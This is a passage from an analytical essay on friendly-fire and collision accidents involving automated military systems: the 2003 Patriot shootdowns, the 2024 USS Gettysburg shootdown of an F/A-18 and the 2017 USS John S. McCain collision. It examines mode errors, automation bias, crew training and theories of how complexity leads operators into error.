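After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This kept the speed of automatic mode for ballistic missiles but added a pause before firing.

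About ten days after the first accident, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars, and *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars placed close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile trajectories. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement at battalion level, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director meant only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode and already had a track that the software classed as a missile, so the first launcher to become available fired.

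The order's effect depended on a setting that it did not mention:

| Battery's mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers brought to ready |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-automatic | Nothing fires | Nothing fires until an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | Nothing fires | The system fires unless an operator stops it |

While the launchers were on standby, the two modes looked the same, so the new precaution had removed the most obvious reminder of which mode the batteries were in. It had also changed what "ready" meant. In semi-automatic mode the order would have done what the director wanted, but in automatic mode it made the batteries fire. Hawley says the director either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure, and it is unclear which.

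The battery crews had little reason to object. To them, a superior had seen a missile track and released the launchers, which looks much like a decision to fire. A mode error usually involves one person and one machine, but here someone at battalion headquarters was mistaken about a setting at the batteries.

The final seconds are less certain. According to the Defense Science Board, the system classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's later, more specific account, the interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker near the expected target and destroys it by collision. The seeker searched for the missile, found nothing there and picked up the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

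An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. Hawley seems right about the abort, because someone would have had to realise within seconds that the launch was unintended and the target false. The order is harder to excuse, but the procedure that made it dangerous was less than two weeks old.

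No school could have taught that procedure in advance, but a battalion could have rehearsed it. Even one rehearsal with a simulated missile track would probably have revealed what "ready" did in automatic mode. A rule that crews repeat the consequence of an order before carrying it out ("launchers to ready, system will fire") might also have caught the error, as might a console that required a separate confirmation whenever a launcher became ready with a live target waiting. The console would have been the more dependable safeguard because it would have worked even if the director had forgotten the rehearsal.

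### Two in eleven or three in twelve

Published accounts count the friendly-fire incidents differently. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley writes that two of 11 ballistic missile engagements hit friendly aircraft. His 2007 review gives a clearer breakdown of the 11 engagements, with nine against real ballistic missiles and two (18%) against the Tornado and the F/A-18.

*Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%. It includes one from two days after the Tornado's loss, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board also correctly lists this as friendly fire, but the Patriot did not shoot. The most useful count for judging Patriot crews is therefore two mistaken shots out of 11. The F-16 incident is a separate case, in which the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one.

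Neither percentage is the chance that Patriot would shoot at a given friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the batteries shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 or so Patriot units in the theatre had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. Suppose there were two million, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of ending in a mistaken shootdown. The expected number of shootdowns is then 2,000,000 × 0.000001 = 2, and the chance of having none is only about 14%. The inputs are illustrative, but the calculation shows how a system can be right almost every time and still fire a large share of its few shots at friendly aircraft.

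The Defense Science Board similarly concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. It still judged the missile defence a substantial success. Eight of the nine engagements against real missiles succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

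Distrusting Patriot also carried risks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission first, so the order in effect took Patriot out of service. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### What the Army taught its crews

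In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how operators could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team took up the question and spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching Patriot crews train.

They concluded that the crews had largely done as the Army taught them. After 1991 the Army had reduced its Patriot crews' experience and training. Its personnel system tended to put inexperienced people in the control vans and at battalion headquarters. Hawley quotes the prevailing motto as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." A series of tests had shown that the software had trouble classifying tracks, but the training courses and procedures did not reflect this. Many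 users still believed that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

The Army's board of inquiry criticised an emphasis on "rote drills" at the expense of judgement. Drills suit tasks with a fixed order, such as moving the battery and setting it up, but an air battle has no fixed order. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, point out that a trainee could meet the standard for every task in sequence and still have no idea how to fight the battle as a whole. Such a trainee lacks a mental model, an understanding of how the parts work together that lets someone predict what an action will do. The F/A-18 accident fits this description well, because bringing launchers to ready is a simple task but it was difficult to know what doing so would cause.

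By the estimates that Hawley and colleagues collected, American Patriot operators qualified much faster than people in comparable jobs:

| Job | Time to qualify |
| --- | --- |
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US en-route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

The American figures are typical minimums. The enlisted course lasted 19 weeks, but more than half of it covered maintenance, leaving fewer than ten weeks for air-battle training. About four months of learning on the job followed. Israeli operators took periodic practical exams and came off alert duty automatically if they failed.

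These numbers make it plausible that American crews had too little practice, but they do not show how much safety would improve with longer training, because Israeli crews did not face the same traffic with the same orders. Air traffic controllers are an even weaker comparison because they direct aircraft themselves all day. Their long apprenticeship is better evidence of how long people take to become expert at active control than of how long they take to become expert at watching a machine that usually works.

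Hawley had warned the Army about this in 1992, in an unpublished paper that applied research on automation to air defence. System and training developers at Fort Bliss did not follow his advice to be cautious with automatic mode. After the 2003 accidents, a senior warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened." It eventually appeared as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). Because it was published after the accidents, outsiders cannot easily judge how specific the original forecast was. Hawley claims only that his field is good at predicting the kinds of error people will make, and says it is very weak at predicting when or how often they will make them.

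Hawley is an informed insider, but the Army had ignored his advice. His review did not compare similar crews who had trained in different ways, so it cannot establish how much of the blame belongs to training. The British board and the Defense Science Board do support his narrower claim that crews had learned to trust the software too readily. *Machine Failing* reaches the same conclusion, but it relies partly on Hawley's accounts, so it is not fully independent support.

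### The same errors in later tests

The Army came to accept that the system is not always right, which Hawley considers its most important change. It also added oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught crews how to query the system about a doubtful classification. But it did not lengthen training substantially, and people still left the control vans before they were properly proficient.

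Hawley and colleagues had warned that adding the known accidents to the syllabus would not be enough. Once crews have rehearsed an anomaly often enough, it becomes another drill, and they may not recognise the next anomaly as the same kind of problem. Hawley's team wanted a coach to take trainees through many varied scenarios and explain why each decision had been good or bad. They also asked whether beginners should first learn on less automated equipment, because software that filters the information and proposes the answer may keep them from learning to find the answer themselves.

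A major software upgrade, PDB-6, was meant to fix many of the faults of 2003. A unit trained for its test from late 2005 to the summer of 2006, but Hawley's team observed that the unit was completing the scheduled events without reaching the required standard. During the test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and conditions likely to cause them, were still far too frequent. Army evaluators concluded that the new software required more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. Ten years later, Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

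Part of the explanation is administrative. If a test revealed an equipment fault, the Army's evaluators could require the programme's managers to submit a plan for fixing it before release. They could only report training faults to the commands responsible, which had no duty to reply. Developers could therefore call an awkward problem a training issue, and often nobody dealt with it. In such cases, prescribing more training did harm because it let a design fault go uncorrected.

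### How much control a crew really has

Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Tornado shootdown supports this. If people approve whatever the software recommends, their approval delays firing but adds hardly any protection, and a battery in semi-automatic mode will hit the same targets as one in automatic.

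The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to explain by over-trust. Commanders had stopped trusting the software and had kept the launchers on standby, which prevented it from firing. Then someone removed that safeguard by giving an order with the wrong mode in mind, and the software could not have fired without the crews' actions. Poor understanding of a system can evidently also lead people to intervene badly, and teaching them not to over-trust it would not fix that.

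A larger gap in the evidence is that the published reviews count the occasions when Patriot fired but not those when a crew rightly rejected a false track, which left no accident to investigate. Hawley's rule is too strong if crews in Iraq rejected many false tracks and about right if they rejected almost none, but the two shootdowns do not show which is true.

*Machine Failing* raises the different objection that more experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, because the IFF problems left them too little time and information to overrule the software. This argument is stronger for ballistic missiles, which may leave only seconds to decide, than for the Tornado. The Patriot crew that shot it down had about a minute by the British estimate, and the board thought that both a delay and a better picture of the airspace would have helped. Training could have encouraged the delay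 but could not have supplied the missing communications equipment.

Hawley writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system, and that it may be unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex one. These doubts are in tension with his calls for longer and better training, but the two positions are compatible if training improves some abilities much more than others. Practice can teach a crew that IFF silence is weak evidence, or what an order will do in each mode. It probably cannot keep someone alert for hours while nothing happens, which was Bainbridge's point about monitoring.

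General Vane asked about alertness, but lapses of attention do not explain either shootdown well. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the track and queried it. In the other shootdown, the director noticed the false missile and responded. Both misunderstood what the system was showing them or what it would do next, and training has the best chance of reducing errors of these kinds. The 2003 accidents are not good evidence for Hawley's pessimism, though it may well be justified for long watches.

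The lesson also applies to AI, although instructors would have to teach crews about a learned classifier from its test record. In the Patriot case, the British board could identify the classification rule that was too broad, and instructors could have taught crews that rule.

### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

Kahn and colleagues, writing for CSET, compared Patriot with Aegis to see how much depends on the organisation using the equipment. The two systems have closely matching settings, but the Army made the most automatic setting its default and drilled crews to act fast. In the Navy, several sailors identify each track, and they could do so by hand even when the system was in an automatic mode. Besides its warning about faulty IFF, the Navy's 1991 training manual placed responsibility on the people at the consoles and described their training as never-ending.

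Two services bought similar automation and taught opposite attitudes towards it, which is good evidence that the technology does not determine how people use it. The comparison also suggests that an organisation can instil automation bias in its operators. If so, lecturing individual operators about their biases would do little while their commanders still rewarded speed.

The comparison cannot prove that the Navy's way is safer, since *Vincennes*, which shot down an airliner in 1988, was an Aegis ship. Kahn and colleagues accept that neither approach prevents accidents. The manual also came out three years after the shootdown, so it is poor evidence of what that crew had learned. According to Hawley and colleagues, the Navy spent more than ten years after the shootdown researching how to train Aegis crews, and concluded that it should teach adaptive decision-making and train whole teams.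 Some of the contrast with the Army may therefore be a result of the shootdown.

The two services also had different jobs. A Patriot battery in Iraq had to stop ballistic missiles with many friendly aircraft overhead, and had a crew of two in a van. An Aegis cruiser has a full combat information centre and faces a different mix of threats. A handful of notorious accidents is not enough to compare the safety of the two systems. A fair comparison would require the number of friendly or civilian aircraft that each system tracked, and how often each crew had to decide under pressure.

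After 2003 the Army tried giving Patriot battalions a new command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, which would take over the decision to fire from the crews in the vans. It included the command post in its test of the new PDB-6 software. But the unit taking part was not adequately trained, and Hawley's team warned that this would undermine any judgement of the command post or the software. When the test produced more friendly-fire incidents, the evaluators could not cleanly separate the effects of the design from those of the training.

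## USS Gettysburg and the Red Sea shootdown, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at F/A-18 fighters that were returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed a second jet. The cruiser's crew thought they were shooting at anti-ship cruise missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea.

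*Gettysburg* was an Aegis cruiser like *Vincennes*, and according to the American Homefront Project (2025) it was the first ship to come out of a controversial, years-long modernisation programme. The mistake was puzzling at first because radar and radio link the ships of a battle group, as Fortune (2024) pointed out. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh's investigators explained much of it in a 152-page report. The Navy released a heavily redacted version on 4 December 2025, with a summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). Faulty equipment and weak training occurred together, as in the Army's test of new Patriot software, but here the published findings make it possible to separate some of their effects.

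### Three ways to recognise a friendly aircraft

*Gettysburg* was in charge of air and missile defence for the whole carrier group. Its crew had three main electronic means of recognising a friendly jet:

- Mode 5 IFF, an encrypted query that only friendly equipment can answer.
- Link 16, the data link shared by ships and aircraft. Each aircraft on it regularly sends out a message giving its own position and identity.
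- Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into one set of tracks.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explained in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* how Mode 5 also acts as a final safeguard. Aegis sends a query automatically before any missile launch and will not fire at a target that gives a valid reply. If a friendly jet's reply is lost, the software allows the shot. A lost reply also gave the crew a reason to fire, because the group was under attack that night and, Eyer wrote, the defending ships in those conditions had to destroy anything they could not positively identify as friendly.

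The three systems all feed the same Aegis software. According to Eyer, faults in that software sometimes delayed Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position messages and reports from the ship's electronic warfare operators. If so, faults in one program could defeat several checks at once. Eyer relied on unnamed informants and wrote months before the Navy released its report, so his details are less certain than the investigators' findings. But TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that a Navy officer later confirmed that a fault in how Aegis worked with IFF affected ships across the fleet.

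### From returning jets to supposed missiles

In *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, Indian Air Force officer Shukla (2026) reconstructed the timeline from the Navy's report. On the evening of 21 December, *Truman* launched its first strike on Houthi positions. *Gettysburg* was without Link 16 from about 18:15 GMT, just before the strike aircraft took off, until shortly after 21:00. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles earlier than the crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group. According to Air Force Times, Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded *Gettysburg*, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern.

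All the strike aircraft had landed by 21:51. Several other aircraft were still flying, including fighters on patrol, F/A-18s that had been refuelling them, and an E-2D radar plane. But people aboard *Gettysburg* believed that every friendly aircraft was back on the carrier.

Several problems then coincided. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce radar coverage until shortly before the missile launches. The E-2D's radar was faulty. A new watch had taken over in the combat information centre, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new operators did not know the IFF system had malfunctioned. The returning jets appeared on their screens as "unknown".

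The crew detected two incoming tracks at 23:23. About a minute later they announced on the radio that they were engaging one. At the time of the first launch, the leading F/A-18 was descending through 2,000 feet at about 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The second jet was five nautical miles behind, at about 5,000 feet. *Gettysburg* fired at it about 40 seconds after the first launch.

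The crew of the first jet watched the missile climb and assumed it was chasing a drone. They ejected after it turned towards them. The second crew saw the explosion and then a second launch, and used their afterburners to try to outrun the new missile. It passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Associated Press reported that the ship had stopped this missile shortly before impact, which would mean someone aboard had noticed the mistake. The aircrew's account in the Navy's report suggests instead that its motor burned out and it missed.

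"Unknown" accurately described what the system could establish about the jets. People then decided that the tracks were missiles, much as the crew of *Vincennes* had decided that an airliner was a fighter. Hours of real attacks made the missile judgment plausible, and if every friendly aircraft had landed, anything still approaching the carrier was likely to be hostile. But an aircraft about to land also descends towards the carrier. Investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him.

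### Equipment faults and errors of use

*Gettysburg* had a history of unreliable equipment. Shukla reports that the watch officer's logbook recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shootdown. The display sometimes showed old IFF data or left out Mode 5 replies. Business Insider adds that early in the deployment the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system that allowed the cruiser to work with other units.

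The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) says that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but the same article lists the IFF malfunction among its causes. The statement cannot be right if it covers electronics and software. The investigators named the ship's deficient IFF and Link 16 equipment among the circumstances that led to the shootdown. The failures on the cruiser and the errors that people made in dealing with them were different things:

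| Equipment or conditions | Error of use |
| --- | --- |
| IFF failed five times in the last five hours | The crew reset it but did not tell the carrier group |
| IFF was not working when the watch changed | The new watch took over without knowing this |
| Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks and went down that evening | The team wrongly believed that it was working properly |
| The cruiser's radar coverage was reduced for a helicopter landing | The team treated newly detected jets as new threats |

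The last entry in the left-hand column was a normal precaution, not a fault. The reports do not specify how much each problem contributed, so the table is not evidence that fixing any one of them would have saved the jet.

The crew did not know that IFF had failed, and a simple calculation shows why that mattered. Suppose, for illustration, that a friendly jet answers 99% of queries when IFF is working, and that a missile never answers. A missing reply is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a jet. Now suppose that IFF is down half the time. The chance of getting no reply from a friendly jet is (0.5 × 0.01) + (0.5 × 1) = 50.5%, so a missing reply is only about twice as likely from a missile. If IFF is definitely down, a missing reply is no evidence of a missile. The same "unknown" on a screen can therefore be strong evidence or worthless, depending on a fault that the screen may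 not show.

Investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). This was a form of automation bias in which the crew only had to assume that IFF and Link 16 would have revealed any friendly aircraft, not believe a false "hostile" label. The investigators described this assumption as "expectation and false belief".

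Oddly, the crew still made this assumption after so many recorded IFF failures, instead of learning to distrust the equipment. One possible explanation is that resets usually restored IFF, so each failure came to seem like a nuisance that someone had already dealt with. The change of watch would have made this worse, because the operators who had to interpret the missing reply had not seen the latest failure.

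Some of the responsibility also belongs to people ashore. Eyer wrote that Navy engineers had rushed the software and delivered it to *Gettysburg* with faults they did not disclose to the crew. His account is hard to reconcile with the Navy's Aegis laboratory's assurance that testers tell the fleet about known limitations. If Eyer was right, the crew could have noticed that replies were missing but had no way to know that the same software might also be delaying other evidence.

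The faults described in the released findings involve IFF, data links and ordinary Aegis software, not AI. In its own summary, the Navy blames weaknesses in training, communication and cohesion. An AI classifier that took its inputs from the same network would also lack the missing data. Unless it had been designed to recognise an IFF failure, it could make the same inference as the crew.

### Nearly five minutes without an order to stop

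The carrier group used command by negation, in which a subordinate commander may act unless a superior cancels the action. When *Gettysburg* announced that it was engaging a target, the admiral or the battle watch captain, the officer who monitored the fight for the admiral, could have stopped it. Investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

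At 23:25 the group's legal adviser noticed friendly-aircraft symbols on what others had identified as a missile. Then someone said on a radio circuit, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Eyer heard that a woman on the carrier had said the jet was friendly but had not been forceful enough to get through.

Both missiles were in the air within about two minutes of the announcement. To prevent the second launch, someone on the carrier would have had to recognise the mistake and give a clear order in well under a minute. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators still thought the admiral should have prevented the second launch. That may have been possible, but it was much harder than the five-minute figure suggests. The rest of the delay was dangerous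 because *Gettysburg* had also targeted a third friendly aircraft, though it never fired.

The cruiser's own crew had a better chance of preventing the first launch. The investigators found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but did not challenge the decision with what the Navy calls "forceful backup", which means speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior may be making a mistake.

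Eyer describes two operators whose information did not reach the captain. By his account, one had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landing, but did not stop the engagement after the radar detected the jet again. The other recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the software. Both had apparently identified the aircraft correctly. The second had also used the console as intended, and a spoken warning would have been safer only because the software was unreliable.

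Shukla argues that command by negation suits a network that works properly, and that commanders should have imposed tighter control once they knew about the faults. This seems right in principle, but in 2003 a rule requiring permission for every shot had in effect taken Patriot out of service. A narrower rule would be less risky, such as requiring the cruiser, when IFF was down, to check by voice with the carrier's approach controllers before engaging an unknown track near the landing route. The first jet had already checked in, so such a call would probably have identified it.

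### A certified crew with little practice as a team

*Gettysburg* and *Truman* deployed together in September 2024 but were apart for nearly 60% of their time under way. In the first three months, the cruiser was with the group on only 23% of the days when the carrier flew aircraft. In the 45 days before the shootdown, it was with the group for seven. The figure for flying days matters most, because on those days the crew could have practised following jets out and back, and the air wing could have learned what the cruiser needed to know.

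The group had also planned a ten-day exercise together before the deployment but cut it to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships on the US East Coast. One official told investigators that the group never had time to find out that something did not work and try another approach. It completed each item and moved on to the next.

Poor preparation for the strike added to the problem. Members of the air wing could not recall anyone from the air-defence command attending the rehearsal. The cruiser's crew had a couple of printed slides, which did not show the plan for the defending fighters or the distances at which the ship and the fighters would hand over responsibility for targets. Many in the combat information centre did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. This was partly a failure to communicate the plan, which console training could not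 have fixed.

A crew of competent operators can still misunderstand the state of its network. One person may know that IFF has just been reset, another that Link 16 was down earlier, and a third that the radar was not covering part of the sky. Someone on the carrier knows that two refuelling aircraft have yet to land. None of these facts seems alarming by itself, and only someone who knows all four can conclude that an unknown aircraft descending towards the carrier may well be friendly.

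Teams therefore also need to practise with broken equipment. An instructor could disable IFF during an exercise, change the watch and then send late aircraft back to the carrier. The crew would have to announce the fault, explain how it affected identification and agree on another way to check. The carrier's staff would need to take part, since they had much of the missing information.

Individual certificates are weak evidence of this ability. The investigators wrote that people had been "trained on, and certified" in forceful backup but failed to use it. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that the watchstanders were not adequately trained or proficient. Both statements can be true if the certificates showed only that sailors had completed the required exercises. Eyer, relying on what others told him, wrote that *Gettysburg* had qualified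 despite a performance that would once have counted as a failure, because the Navy had too few cruisers to hold one back.

There is some evidence that the software faults alone did not make a shootdown inevitable. More than 30 US warships took part in the Red Sea fighting, and the IFF problem was not confined to *Gettysburg*. Yet Business Insider calls this the most serious friendly-fire incident of the campaign. The comparison is rough, because the other ships may never have faced a helicopter landing, a change of watch and returning jets at the same time. The investigators also thought that physiological and psychological factors, possibly including fatigue, may have impaired the crew's judgement. Better practice can only partly compensate for that.

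### Accountability and what remains secret

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame when he signed off the investigation. He wrote that he had failed to assess "the total risk accumulated" in the carrier group, including the condition of its equipment and the proficiency of its crews. He thought an accurate assessment would have led to more questions and better support. His command could see the combination of unreliable IFF, time apart and a shortened exercise before anyone aboard *Gettysburg* had to decide whether to fire.

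The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives. It also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to make sure future training includes lessons from accidents. It has not published results showing whether crews now handle a degraded network better.

The Navy also redacted names, punishments and many of the report's conclusions, and officials said only that they had taken appropriate action. Public accounts differ on why the captain left in January 2025. Air Force Times says that the Navy relieved Hodges of command, while The Washington Times describes the end of a standard two-year tour. Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of Navy units and commands so that they could change their practices.

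## How complexity leads operators into error

Blaming a military accident on complexity, as writers often do, explains little unless they specify what made the system complex. An outsider can check at least three aspects of complexity: how many states a system can be in, whether its settings affect one another in ways the console does not show, and how much work it takes to verify an output.

### States, interactions and checks

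A system's state is the combination of all its current settings. If the settings are independent, the number of possible states is the product of the number of options for each setting. Ten on/off switches allow 2^10 = 1,024 states, and an eleventh switch doubles that. If a crew needed ten minutes to rehearse each state, rehearsing all 1,024 would take about 170 hours.

That count overstates the difficulty when each switch works independently of the others, because the crew then has only ten things to learn. It is more realistic when one switch's effect depends on another. Ten switches form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and any of these may interact. In 2003, the order to bring Patriot launchers to ready had a different effect in each mode, so an officer who understood both settings separately could still get the combination wrong.

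The work of checking an output can also be counted, in readings, steps or seconds. On *Vincennes*, the crew had to read an aircraft's altitude twice and subtract to find out whether it was climbing. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, call this burden verification complexity. It can be high even when a system has few settings. A neural network that labels images may have no settings for an analyst to get wrong, but an analyst who doubts a label still has to check it against the image and perhaps other sources.

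### Three explanations of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are "normal", meaning that the system's structure makes them unavoidable in the long run. A small fault spreads quickly through a tightly coupled system, so somebody at the centre needs the authority to act at once. But a complex system fails in ways nobody foresaw, so the people on the spot who understand it need freedom to improvise, and an organisation can't fully provide both this freedom and central authority.

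*Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, gives an example from 1979, when American missile-warning computers reported a major Soviet attack after somebody loaded data from a training tape just as a circuit failed briefly at a ground station. No instructor would have thought to train a crew for that coincidence. Adding safeguards may not help either, because each one adds another part that can interact with the rest, as the Army found when it put Patriot launchers on standby.

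Researchers who study high-reliability organisations look at places where such accidents are rare. Crews on the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines, for example, run dangerous, intricate equipment and have excellent safety records. The researchers credit the crews' habits of deferring to whoever knows most about the problem, studying small failures before large ones occur, and shifting authority between the centre and the front line as the situation demands. The last habit directly addresses Perrow's dilemma. Experienced operators may even bypass a procedure when following it would do harm. Ding objects that many of the military operations in these studies, such as flying outside combat, protected safety from competing goals, a protection that air-defence crews do not have.

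Ding's own theory starts earlier, when the military buys the software. Contractors have traditionally used a "waterfall" process, in which they write the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver, finishing each stage before starting the next. Operators mostly see the product at the testing stage, when changing the basic design costs too much. As a result, awkward displays and known faults stay in, and designers never learn how crews will use the system. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that put 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage. He also quotes Hawley on an early version of Patriot's controls: "An insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army sent that interface to the troops because it had already paid for it.

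The three explanations have different implications for training:

| Explanation | What training can do | What would count against the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal accidents | Reduce familiar errors, but not cover interactions that nobody foresaw | Accidents with known causes and available fixes |
| High-reliability organisations | Prevent most accidents, if it produces real expertise and people may use it | Frequent accidents among expert, rested crews |
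| Software development | Help crews work around flaws that earlier feedback would have removed | Frequent accidents with systems that operators helped to design |

One accident can fit all three explanations, since a crew may be badly trained on a badly designed system that is also complex and tightly coupled. Ding accepts this, so he looks for facts that only one explanation would predict.

### Sixty ways to steer a destroyer

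Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait when it turned left into the tanker's path. The collision killed ten American sailors and injured 48. The case is a useful test because the destroyer was not in combat and its steering equipment worked throughout. However, the console involved was used for steering, not identifying targets, so the case is evidence more about modes and displays than about AI.

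Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau (2018) described the ship's controls in *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain*. Sailors could steer from five stations, including the helm and the lee helm, which were neighbouring seats on the bridge, and aft steering, an auxiliary post for emergencies. They could steer by hand in a computer-assisted mode or in "backup manual", which bypassed the steering computer. They could also gang the two propellers' throttles, so that moving one throttle moved both.

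Suppose only the helm and the lee helm could control the throttles. Both throttles could be at either seat, ganged or separate, which makes four arrangements, and splitting them between the seats adds two more. Five steering stations, two manual modes and six throttle arrangements give 5 × 2 × 6 = 60 states. This figure is rough because it omits the autopilot and the software may have ruled out some combinations. The bridge team needed only two of the 60 that morning, one before the captain's order and one after it.

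At 04:36 the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had the crew switch to backup manual. In that mode a crew member at any station could take over the steering without asking the person at the station that had it. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* explains that this removed a safeguard, since a transfer otherwise required action by two people.

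At about 05:19 Sanchez saw the helmsman struggling to hold the course and work the throttles at the same time, so he ordered the lee helm to take the throttles. According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, dated 23 October 2017, the steering went to the lee helm as well, without the watch team's knowledge. The crew also separated the throttles during the transfer. Sanchez had not ordered either of these additional changes.

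The helmsman had been holding the rudder one to four degrees to the right to stay on course. The transfer centred the rudder, so the ship began to drift left. When his wheel had no effect, he reported that he had lost steering, though the sailor in the next seat now controlled it. Sanchez ordered the crew to slow the ship. The lee helmsman, who did not realise that the throttles were separate, slowed only the left propeller. The right one kept turning at the 20-knot setting for another 68 seconds and pushed the ship further left.

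Sailors in aft steering then took control and tested the rudder by swinging it 33 degrees to the left. The Singapore investigators found that the sailors did not centre it before changing modes, which made the turn faster. Air Force Times' *Sailors driving the McCain were not qualified to be on watch* reports that the team moved the steering between bridge consoles five times before the impact. The ships collided just before 05:24, about three minutes after the helmsman's report.

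This was a mode error that spread from one person to the rest of the bridge crew. The helmsman's actions would have been right if he had still controlled the steering, and the lee helmsman's would have been right if the throttles had been ganged. The crew then began an emergency procedure for a steering failure that had not happened, and nobody on the bridge checked whether it had.

### What the bridge team had learned

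The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civilian transport accidents, also examined the collision because it involved a merchant ship. Its findings, which the boating magazine PassageMaker reprinted, strongly criticize the crew's training, which did not ensure that they could carry out basic tasks such as transferring steering and thrust between stations. The written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to make these transfers either. The crew on watch were also acutely fatigued, especially the lee helmsman.

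Several of the sailors had come on temporary assignment from a ship with quite different steering controls, and nobody had trained them on this ship's controls. The US Navy told the Singapore investigators that the people responsible for training the watch did not know the system well enough. Even the most senior officer in charge of the training standards lacked a general understanding of how to transfer steering between consoles. The Navy concluded that nobody on the bridge team, including the captain and his deputy, was properly trained to operate the console during a steering emergency.

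The NTSB also pointed to an emergency override button on the console that would have returned steering control to the helm. The board thought that pressing it would probably have prevented the collision. This is a strong case for training, because a short lesson could have covered the button. Besides a drill for loss of steering, the crew needed the habit of asking which station had control, since an operator who mistakes a change of mode for a breakdown may start the wrong drill.

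These facts fit the high-reliability account well. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Ding answers that Sanchez had grown used to backup manual mode partly because he could not understand some of the automatic functions during sea trials. Bypassing the normal way of working, which high-reliability theorists often regard as a strength, removed a safeguard. But those theorists want experts to have this freedom, and nobody on this bridge was an expert on the console. A bigger problem for them is that the same Navy produced both the model carriers and this bridge team, so good habits in one part of an organisation evidently do not spread to the others by themselves.

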